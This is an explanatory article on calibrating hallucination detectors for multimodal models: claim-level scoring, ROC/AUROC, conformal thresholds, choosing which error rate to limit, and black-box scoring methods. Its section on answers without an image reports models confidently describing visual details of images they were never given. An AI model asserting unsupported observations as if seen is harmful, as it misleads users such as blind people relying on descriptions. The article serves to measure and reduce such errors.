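# Calibrating hallucination detectors for multimodal models to a chosen error rate

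## What a hallucination detector does and what it means to calibrate one

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read invoices, draft radiology reports and answer questions about what a camera sees. The wider term multimodal model also covers programs that take video or audio. All of these models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements the input does not support. A hallucination detector gives each statement a score. Calibrating the detector means using labelled examples to decide how to read that score, in particular how high it must be before a statement reaches the user.

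### From a photograph to a sentence

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design. A visual encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A projection network converts those features into "visual tokens", which have the same format as the word pieces (tokens) that a language model handles. The language model takes in the visual tokens V together with the user's prompt X and writes its response Y one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the steps:

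p(Y | X, V) = p(y₁ | X, V) × p(y₂ | X, V, y₁) × p(y₃ | X, V, y₁, y₂) × …

No step in this procedure compares a finished sentence with the picture. The image influences the next token, but so do the words already written and the language patterns the model learned from its training text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work observing that most hallucinations arise when those patterns outweigh the visual evidence. In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) give the example of a model that may call a lemon purple when the picture also shows an aubergine. They also asked yes/no questions about settings, such as weather or place, that often go with the contents of a picture or question. Half the correct answers were "no", but about 80% of the answers given were "yes", and accuracy was at most 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

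### Kinds of hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a dog asleep on a grey sofa, with a mug on the floor beside a table. A model writes, "A dog is asleep on a blue sofa next to a television remote, and there is a mug on the table." The remote is an object hallucination, because there is no remote in the picture. The blue sofa is an attribute hallucination, because the sofa exists but is grey. The mug on the table is a relation hallucination, because the mug and the table are both present but the mug is on the floor.

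Research began with objects and later expanded to attributes and relations, as *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts. Papers define these types differently. Park and colleagues add a fourth type for the whole scene ("sunny", "office"). *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts wrong numbers and sizes as attribute errors, along with a false claim that a cup is on a table, which Park and colleagues would call a relation error. Figures for a single type are therefore hard to compare across papers.

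*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Its diary study collected 551 entries from 20 blind and low-vision people who spent two weeks using an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About 8% of the one-sentence photo descriptions contained a hallucination, and 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. The errors included wrong addresses, cooking times and medication doses, and one participant had trouble boarding a plane after the app misread a seat number. Newer models will have different error rates, but the participants' difficulty in noticing such errors does not depend on the model. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that 15 blind and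 low-vision users identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims when they could compare several responses to the same image as when they had a single description.

### Splitting, scoring and cutting

Scoring a whole response at once is wasteful for long descriptions. If each statement is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a description with ten statements contains at least one error about 65% of the time, and rejecting it discards about nine good statements along with the bad one. Many methods therefore split the response into claims, which are short statements that someone could check separately. A prompted language model can do the splitting. The detector then scores each claim, giving higher scores to claims that are more likely to be supported. It accepts claims that score above a threshold, τ, and flags the rest, which the service removes or marks. ConfLVLM, the method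 of Li and colleagues, follows this pattern and merges the accepted claims back into a response.

With invented scores and τ = 0.7, the description of the dog comes out as follows.

| Claim | In the photograph | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Correct | 0.96 | Accept |
| There is a mug | Correct | 0.88 | Accept |
| There is a television remote | Hallucinated object | 0.75 | Accept |
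| The dog is asleep | Correct | 0.64 | Flag |
| The sofa is blue | Hallucinated attribute | 0.41 | Flag |
| The mug is on the table | Hallucinated relation | 0.30 | Flag |

The detector has made one mistake of each kind, accepting the false claim about the remote and flagging the true claim that the dog is sleeping. Raising τ to 0.8 would flag both claims, and lowering it to 0.6 would accept both. No threshold gets both right, because the false claim scored higher than the true one.

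Setting a threshold also requires a graded score. Park and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for returning only a verdict of "hallucinated" or "truthful", which leaves a user with nothing to adjust.

Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors for text models, sorts them into three groups. Black-box detectors use only the generated text, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use the model's internal activations. Customers often have only black-box access. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial interfaces typically return only the output tokens. A black-box detector can still send the same question several times or use a second model to assess the answer.

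A post-hoc method works on a model's outputs and leaves the model unchanged, so retraining the model or changing how it picks tokens is not post-hoc. Detection and calibration can both be post-hoc, so a service can add them to a model it does not own.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

An imaginary service uses a model to describe photographs to blind users. Its staff have collected 1,000 photographs, picked one claim from the model's description of each, and had people check the claims against the photographs. They labeled 200 claims as hallucinated and 800 as correct. The 20% rate is invented, though it is close to the rate of wrong answers in the diary study. The service now wants to calibrate its detector, which could mean either of two tasks.

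The first job is to make the score read as a true probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define perfect calibration in this sense as

P(claim is correct | score = s) = s for every score s that occurs.

If a detector is calibrated, 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin.

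Raw scores usually fail this test, mostly because they are too high. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models on questions about medical images. The largest Qwen3-VL model they tested averaged 95.4% confidence and 65.1% accuracy.

Several standard repairs exist, and each fits a function that turns old scores into new ones:

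- Temperature scaling converts a score s to its log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), divides by a fitted number T and converts back. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Platt scaling, a close relative, also fits a shift. With so few numbers to fit, both can manage with little labelled data.
- Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function. It can correct more complicated distortions but needs more labels.
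- Binning replaces each score with the share of correct claims among the labelled examples in the same bin.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression work well for correcting confidence scores. When Byun and colleagues had models state their confidence on closed questions (those with a fixed set of answers), the mid-sized models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.243. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.038 and isotonic regression to 0.029.

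The second job is to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit the user has set. For this, the score can be a similarity measure with no natural unit instead of a probability, since only the order of the claims affects which ones lie above the threshold. If the service applies a strictly increasing function to all its scores, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, the threshold changes with them and the same claims pass.

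A detector can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, as two extreme examples show. Detector A gives all 1,000 claims a score of 0.8. Since 80% of the claims are correct, it is perfectly calibrated in the first sense, but it is useless for the second because any τ below 0.8 accepts all 200 hallucinations and any other τ flags every claim. Detector B gives every hallucinated claim 0.92 and every correct claim 0.97. These scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since a claim with a score of 0.92 is never correct, and the average gap between score and truth is 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.208. But with τ = 0.95, Detector B separates the two groups perfectly.

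Real detectors show a milder version of the same split. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on 600 responses from small text models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had the lowest calibration error (0.083) but was not among the two best methods at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its scores also had to be reversed first, because on these models it rated correct responses as more suspicious than incorrect ones.

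A service that needs a guaranteed limit on errors has to set its threshold on labelled data for that purpose, whether or not it has already calibrated the scores. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, accepting only claims that score above 0.9 would leave fewer than 10% errors among the accepted claims. But Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that calibration is never perfect in practice, and a small average gap between scores and actual accuracy can hide a large gap just above the threshold. Even perfectly calibrated scores would not directly give the share of all hallucinations that are accepted.

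### Ranking quality: the ROC curve and AUROC

How many correct claims a detector rejects to stay within a given error limit depends on how well it ranks correct claims above hallucinated ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well it does this. As τ falls from a value so high that the detector accepts nothing, the curve plots the share of hallucinated claims accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct claims accepted on the vertical axis. A good detector's curve climbs steeply before it moves to the right, while the curve of a detector that guesses follows the diagonal.

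The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes this in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. A value below 0.5 means that hallucinated claims tend to score higher than correct ones. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes AUROC for patients as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For claims, it is the probability that a random correct claim scores higher than a random hallucinated one, with ties counting as half. The dog description has three correct and three hallucinated claims, which makes nine pairs. Only the pair of the sleeping dog and the remote is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The service's data has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that 136,000 of them are in the right order. Detector A has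 an AUROC of 0.5, and Detector B has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change it. Byun and colleagues found that the stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on closed questions had an AUROC of 0.600 both before and after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because its flat steps create ties. Better ranking requires new information. When Byun and colleagues added a signal for whether the answer was grounded in the image, AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points on average. Recent evaluations therefore report ranking and calibration separately. For example, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports both AUROC and ECE.

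*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers are lost when a model's confidence ranks its answers imperfectly. It simulates a text model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model must discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Published values for factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. These figures concern text models answering from memory, and the exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated scores, but an image hallucination detector with similar ranking quality would lead to the same kind of loss.

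AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a service has to use a single one. AUROC does not show where to set τ or what error rate to expect at that threshold on unlabelled photographs.

### Split calibration and the rank argument

The usual way to choose τ with a guarantee is conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make few assumptions about the data and none about the quality of the model. The simplest version, split calibration, uses one set of data to build the detector, including any repair of its scores, and a separate calibration set only to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the sets are kept separate because a model tends to fit its training examples too closely. The scores of those examples therefore look better than the scores of new ones, and a threshold based on them would be too optimistic.

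The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A set of examples is exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

If n calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable and have no ties, all (n+1)! orderings are equally likely. The new score holds any given position, say third from the top, in n! of them, so its chance of landing there is n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1). *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this derivation. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it works for any detector.

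Suppose the service had labelled just nine hallucinated claims and set the threshold τ at their highest score. A tenth hallucinated claim would get through only if it outscored all nine, which has a 1 in 10 chance. This probability averages over the draw of the nine claims as well as the tenth, so an unlucky set of nine can give a higher chance. The 1 in 10 figure is the same for a poor detector as for a good one, but the poor detector will flag more correct claims because its τ will be higher relative to their scores.

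With its 200 hallucinated claims, the service can set its error rate in much finer steps, because a new hallucinated claim is equally likely to fall into any of 201 positions, each with a probability of about 0.5%.

This is also why the service took one claim from each photograph. Ten claims about one blurred picture tend to be wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 100 pictures would not be interchangeable with a claim from a new picture. The photographs must also be interchangeable with new ones. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that blind users' pictures are often blurry or badly lit, so the service should draw its calibration photographs from its own users rather than from a collection of professional images.

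## Choosing which error rate to limit, and how strictly

Before the photo-description service sets τ, its staff must decide which error rate to limit. A detector can accept a hallucination or flag a correct claim, and several rates measure these mistakes. A threshold that holds one rate at 5% can leave another at 40%.

### Four error rates

Suppose that at some threshold the service's detector accepts 10 of the 200 hallucinated claims and 480 of the 800 correct ones.

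- Missed-hallucination rate = P(score > τ | claim is hallucinated). This is the share of hallucinated claims that the detector accepts, here 10/200, or 5%.
- False-alarm rate = P(score ≤ τ | claim is correct). This is the share of correct claims that the detector flags, here 320/800, or 40%.
- Accepted-error rate = P(claim is hallucinated | score > τ). This is the share of accepted claims that are hallucinated, here 10/490, or 2.0%.
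- Response error rate = P(L > λ), where L is the total error left in a response after filtering and λ is the tolerance, the amount of error allowed in one response. With λ = 0, it is the share of responses that still contain any error.

The response error rate can be high even when the accepted-error rate is low. If 2% of accepted claims are wrong, a filtered description with ten independent claims contains at least one error about 18% of the time.

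Published error rates sometimes confuse claims with responses. In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe 87.8% as the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's claims, but in the body of the paper they describe it as the share of the model's responses that were erroneous. The second description must be correct, because their results for a filter that drops claims at random imply that only about a third of the claims were wrong.

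The term "false positive" is also ambiguous, so a buyer who asks for "at most 5% false positives" could get a limit on either of two error rates. *FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a hallucination that the detector accepts as truthful, while *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a correct answer that the detector flags.

### Which rate suits which use

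The missed-hallucination rate suits screening, where a missed error can do serious harm and a flag causes little inconvenience. If the service reads out medication doses, a flag might only mean that the user asks a pharmacist. A 5% limit means the detector catches at least 95% of the wrong doses, however many there are.

The false-alarm rate matters most when people check whatever the detector flags. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, point out that false alarms use up limited review capacity, so they compare detectors by how many hallucinations each one catches at false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%. Their tasks include reading handwritten cheques. In the running example, reviewers would receive 510 of every 1,000 claims, and 320 of those claims would actually be correct.

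For reports that nobody checks, the accepted-error rate is closer to what the reader cares about. A blind user, for example, hears only the accepted claims and wants to know how many of them are wrong. If people use a response as a whole, as with a radiology report, the response error rate is better, because one invented finding can spoil the whole report.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these error rates. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) note that when one class is rare, a small overall error can hide a large error within that class. If 2.5% of claims are hallucinated, a detector that accepts every claim is 97.5% accurate but misses every hallucination.

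### The effect of the base rate

The accepted-error rate depends on how common hallucinations are. Write π for the base rate (the share of all claims that are hallucinated), m for the missed-hallucination rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

accepted-error rate = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

In the example, π = 0.2, m = 0.05 and f = 0.4. If half of the 1,000 claims were hallucinated, the same detector would accept 25 hallucinations and 300 correct claims, and the accepted-error rate would rise from 2.0% to 7.7% (25/325). The ROC curve would not change, because it plots only m against 1 − f. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test's result without considering how common the condition is.

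Base rates vary widely. In Cherif's benchmark of small text models, 2.5% of answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions were hallucinated, compared with 74% for open-domain questions and 93% for questions designed to mislead. The table applies the example's detector to these base rates, assuming that m and f stay the same. This assumption is optimistic because misleading questions may also produce more convincing errors.

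| Share of claims hallucinated | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 74% | 19% |
| 93% | 53% |

Many test sets contain equal numbers of true and false claims, and a threshold set on one of them will be wrong for ordinary captions. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on both a balanced set and the model's own captions, where 20.6% of object claims were hallucinated. With a guaranteed 20% limit on the accepted-error rate, their basic filter could accept 75% of the caption claims but only 28% of the balanced set. Accepting every claim would meet any limit above the base rate, and 20% was just below the captions' base rate, so the filter had little to remove. This made the limit easier to meet for the captions, even though the scores ranked those claims less well than the balanced ones.

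### Limits on both misses and false alarms

A service might want to miss at most 5% of hallucinations and also flag at most 5% of correct claims. To meet the first limit, τ must be at or above the 95th percentile of scores for hallucinated claims. To meet the second, τ must be at or below the 5th percentile of scores for correct claims. A single threshold can meet both limits only if the 95th percentile for hallucinated claims is no higher than the 5th percentile for correct claims, which means that the two groups' scores barely overlap.

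Simić (2020), in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, gives an identity that links the quantities. In the notation used here, it is

πm + (1 − π)f + accuracy = 1.

Raising τ lowers m, and the decrease is split between a rise in accuracy and a rise in f. Simić's own test case was a neural network that judges whether a sample of numbers comes from a normal distribution. It originally rejected 12.8% of normal samples and accepted 5% of non-normal ones. Holding the false rejection rate at 1% raised the false acceptance rate to 31%, and holding the false acceptance rate at 1% raised the false rejection rate to 19.8%.

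One remedy is a much better score. If the scores of hallucinated and correct claims followed two bell curves of equal width, meeting both 5% limits would take an AUROC of about 0.99, while the detector in the running example would have about 0.91. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 that misses 5% of hallucinations would flag 57% of correct claims.

The other remedy is to use two thresholds and let a person judge the claims that score between them. The service accepts claims above the upper threshold, which it sets to limit misses, and rejects claims below the lower threshold, which it sets to limit false alarms. Kalan and colleagues, building on a 2014 framework by Lei, look for the rule that meets both limits with the smallest possible undecided band.

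In the example, the existing threshold becomes the upper one. Suppose a lower threshold rejects 40 correct claims (5% of the correct claims) and 120 hallucinations. The band between the two thresholds then holds 280 correct claims and 70 hallucinations, so people review 350 of the 1,000 claims.

A service may instead start from the number of claims its staff can review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that if the score p is a well-calibrated probability, reviewing the claims closest to 0.5 adds the most correct decisions, because an automatic decision is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. This approach gives no guarantee on either error rate. The paper also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers do, and their errors on the claims they review add to those the thresholds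 allow.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

A different calibration set would have produced a different threshold and therefore a different error rate. Write D for the calibration set, τ(D) for the threshold it produces and R for the true error rate at that threshold. A guarantee on average states that

average of R(τ(D)) over all possible D ≤ α,

where α is the target, the highest error rate the user will accept. A high-confidence guarantee states that

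P(R(τ(D)) > α) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over the draw of D. Statisticians call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 5% or less. The value of δ says nothing about how many claims are wrong. It is the risk that the calibration set was misleading.

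The gap between the two guarantees can be large. In the earlier example of nine hallucinated claims, the missed-hallucination rate was 10% on average. But the true rate is above 10% whenever all nine scores fall among the lowest 90% of hallucination scores, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. The true rate is above 20% with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%.

More labels narrow the spread but don't remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the realised rate exactly follows a Beta distribution if the draws are independent and no scores are tied. With the service's 200 hallucinated claims and a target of 5% on average, the threshold can let at most 9 of them through. The true missed-hallucination rate would then be above 5% for 45% of calibration sets. For 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the threshold can let at most 5 through, so it will flag more correct claims.

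Simić points out that an average guarantee, taken literally, requires a fresh calibration sample for every new case. The high-confidence version better suits a service that calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for a year. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, takes this view of a rule that is set once and reused, and converts a chosen α and δ into a specific threshold. FactTest also offers a high-confidence guarantee, while ConfLVLM's holds only on average.

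A limit on the accepted-error rate may also apply only to a ratio of averages. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) controls the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances. Suppose two calibration sets are equally likely, and one leads to 500 accepted claims with 10 errors while the other leads to 20 accepted claims with 10 errors. The controlled ratio is 20/520, or 3.8%, but half the time the service gets a threshold at which 50% of accepted claims are wrong. The paper adds a confidence level of 1 − δ, but this covers an earlier step that uses separate data. The guarantee still averages over the final calibration set, so a δ in a theorem does not by itself show whether the guarantee holds for the particular calibration set used or only on average.

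### Target and tolerance

Limits on whole responses need two settings. Li and colleagues require

P(L ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

so the tolerance λ says how much error makes a response a failure, and the target α says how often failures may happen.

The total error L can give serious mistakes more weight. For scene descriptions, Li and colleagues count 3 for an invented object and 1 for any other error. The unfiltered description of the dog therefore has a total error of 5: 3 for the remote, 1 for the blue sofa and 1 for the mug on the table. At τ = 0.7, the only false claim left is the one about the remote, so the total falls to 3. The filtered description passes if λ = 3 and fails if λ = 2, whereas a description with two wrong colours, with a total of 2, would pass at either setting.

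Changing λ can matter more than changing α. If α = 0.1, setting λ = 0 means that at most 10% of responses may contain any error, but with λ = 3 every response could contain a wrong colour and the service would still meet its target. Neither setting limits how bad the failures are, since responses with total errors of 4 and 40 each count as one failure.

The weights should reflect how much harm an error does in the particular use, and someone has to judge that. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of medical models on chest X-rays, used a language model to grade severity and found that 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs, depending on the model, contained at least one hallucination with direct clinical impact. Those grades were within one level of human grades in 97.1% of the cases compared. Agreement within one level can still include confusing the most severe level with the one below it, and a service that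 limits severe errors depends on that distinction.

### Abstention and lost claims

A detector that flags everything is useless, but only its false-alarm rate, at 100%, shows this. Its missed-hallucination rate is zero. Its response error rate is also zero, because Li and colleagues, like others, assign no error to an empty response. Its accepted-error rate is undefined, which in practice nobody counts as a violation.

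When Xu and colleagues asked for a guaranteed accepted-error rate of 5% on LLaVA-1.5's captions, their filter accepted no claims. At 10%, it accepted 24%, or 34% when the system could re-examine parts of the image. FactTest also rejects every answer when it has too few labelled hallucinations to support the requested limit.

Even when a system answers some questions, empty responses can flatter its results. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two effects. If N is the event that a response keeps at least one claim, then

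P(no unsupported claim) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(no unsupported claim | N).

They filtered answers from text models that search documents before replying. With a 95% target, GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to only 17.2% of the questions in one dataset, and 89.1% of those answers were fully supported. The formula gives an overall success rate of about 98%, which is above the target. But a user who received an answer had an 11% chance of seeing an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% the target seemed to allow.

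The filter also reduced the share of all questions that received a fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%. Small calibration sets account for part of this loss, because with only 30 questions in each, the lowest available setting that met the 95% target was about 97%. Across the two models and three datasets that Rehman and Yeh tested, filtering at the 95% target left 17% to 60% of answers non-empty and kept 11% to 43% of claims.

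Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting other figures beside the error rate, including the share of true claims kept, the share of responses that are not empty, and the share of those non-empty responses that are free of errors. They also check whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, since a response can keep several true but trivial claims and lose the one the user needed.

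A guarantee on one error rate does not determine these figures. Two detectors can both miss 5% of hallucinations while one keeps 60% of correct claims and the other keeps 10%. Zwart fixes the threshold first, then measures such figures on a second labelled set that was not used to choose it. The photo-description service would need to set aside some of its labelled photographs for this before calibrating.

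## Scoring claims when only the model's outputs are available

The photo-description service needs a score before it can set τ, and the scores it can use depend on whether its supplier returns token probabilities or only text. Hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally, are available only to people who run the model themselves. At any level of access, a useful score has to depend on the image.

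### Answers without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without supplying any images. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Adding instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

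A multimodal model can answer a question about an image correctly without seeing the image. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists and all the frontier models tested on held-out questions. Models can often infer the answer from the question's wording and general knowledge, so neither accuracy nor confident detail shows that a model used the image.

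Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a training loss higher than that of the best model overall by only

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the question. When questions are predictable it is close to zero, and training gives a model little reason to look. The ten open models in the study produced mirages for 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images. Retraining cut this to between 3% and 18%, with most of the remaining failures on wrong images of the right kind, such as a different X-ray. A customer of a closed model cannot retrain it.

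A detector can miss hallucinations if its score measures how plausible a claim sounds rather than whether it matches the image. "The banana is yellow" would then score highly even for a photograph of a green banana. A service can test a score by replacing the original photographs with blank ones, and with other users' photographs of similar scenes. If the scores barely fall, they mostly reflect the wording of the claims.

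### Scores from text alone

The simplest score is the model's stated confidence. The service asks the model how sure it is of a claim, from 0 to 100, and divides the answer by 100. This takes one short request but ranks claims poorly. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 across 17 text datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, while three measures of agreement among repeated answers averaged 0.68 to 0.69.

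Agreement scores assume that a model's guesses vary from one attempt to the next, while its well-founded statements stay the same. The service sends the same photograph and prompt N more times and scores each claim c by

s(c) = (number of new responses that support c) / N.

For short answers, semantic entropy does a similar job. The service groups the N answers by meaning and computes

SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

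where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Low entropy means agreement, so the detector score is −SE. If seven of ten readings of a cheque give $150 and three give $160, SE is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0.

Agreement among sampled answers doesn't reveal a hallucination when the model makes the same mistake every time. Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it is when the model always gives the correct answer.

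Tests on the team's 154 handwritten cheques revealed another problem with grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. A misread digit hardly changes an embedding, so different readings can end up in the same group. When GPT-5.4 read the cheques, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing. A variant that uses the similarities without forming groups reached 0.774, so the readings did contain useful disagreement. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, the same variant reached only 0.581.

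Agreement scores are also expensive, because each photograph needs several complete responses. A separate image-text model is cheaper. The best known is CLIP, which turns an image into a vector u and a sentence into a vector w, and whose training brings matching pairs close together. The score is their cosine similarity:

s(c) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖).

BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for biomedical images, and LayoutLMv3 handles scanned documents by combining the words with their positions on the page. All of these models need only the claim's text and the original image, so they work with any supplier's model.

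In tests of ConfLVLM, Li and colleagues found that filtering with a CLIP score removed fewer claims from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions than filtering with scores based on the model's own probabilities. The CLIP score did less well on other models, and they suggest this is because those models' claims are longer and more detailed.

### Asking the model for Yes or No

With token probabilities, the service can show a model the photograph and a claim, ask whether the claim is true, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, define the score as

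s(c) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Dividing P(Yes) by the sum of P(Yes) and P(No) removes the effect of any probability the model gave to other words. If P(Yes) is 0.6 and P(No) is 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

They compared this score with CLIP, with the average probability of the claim's own tokens, and with a score from hidden states. The images were everyday scenes from the COCO collection, invoices, and photographs of particular bird species, dog breeds and car models. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

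| Images and model | CLIP | Token probability | Hidden states | Yes probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 |
| COCO, Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 |
| COCO, Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 |
| COCO, Qwen3-VL | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
| Birds, dogs and cars, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 |
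| Birds, dogs and cars, Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

The Yes probability ranked claims best in all nine settings. CLIP helped somewhat on LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model, but was close to chance on the COCO claims of the other four models, which fits the explanation about longer claims.

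With the Yes probability, each model checks its own claims, so it can give its own mistakes high scores. The AUROC on COCO was lowest for Qwen3-VL, the newest model. It gave its hallucinated claims an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for LLaVA-1.5. All five models are small, so a service that uses a larger one would have to measure the AUROC again.

Some interfaces do not return the two probabilities needed to compute the ratio. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for five candidates per token but got only one. But calibration does not require the same model to write and check a claim, so a service that buys its descriptions from a closed model could use an open model as the checker.

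### Blanking, cropping and flipping the image

A high Yes probability does not show how much the image contributed to it. Xu and colleagues measure that contribution by changing the image. Let ℓ(v) be the average log-probability of the claim's tokens when the model sees image v:

ℓ(v) = (1/|c|) Σ log p(cₜ | v, prompt, earlier tokens),

where |c| is the number of tokens in the claim. The blank-image score is

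s(c) = ℓ(photograph) − ℓ(black image).

A claim that is merely plausible is about as likely with a black image as with the photograph, so it scores near zero. On 1,440 claims about whether an object was present, half of them false, the score had an AUROC of 0.838 with LLaVA-1.5. The plain likelihood ℓ(photograph) reached 0.808, so subtracting the likelihood with the black image added only 0.030. In a smaller test on 360 claims, subtracting the black-image likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.807, but subtracting the likelihood under a text-only prompt lowered it to 0.769. CLIP reached 0.785 on these claims, far above its results in the table, probably because short claims like "there is a kite" suit it.

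Small objects are easy to miss in a full photograph, so Xu and colleagues also score five enlarged crops and keep the highest likelihood:

s(c) = max(ℓ(photograph), ℓ(crop 1), …, ℓ(crop 5)) − ℓ(black image).

In another test, this raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.862, and to 0.882 when CLIP chose the crops. Taking the maximum works better than averaging because most crops do not contain the object.

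Blanking fails on claims about left and right. Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a chair. Removing the image makes "the dog is to the left of the chair" less likely, but it makes "the dog is to the right of the chair" less likely too, since both claims mention objects that were in the picture. On 996 such claims, the blank-image score had an AUROC of 0.574. Xu and colleagues replaced the black image with a mirror image:

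s(c) = ℓ(photograph) − ℓ(mirrored photograph).

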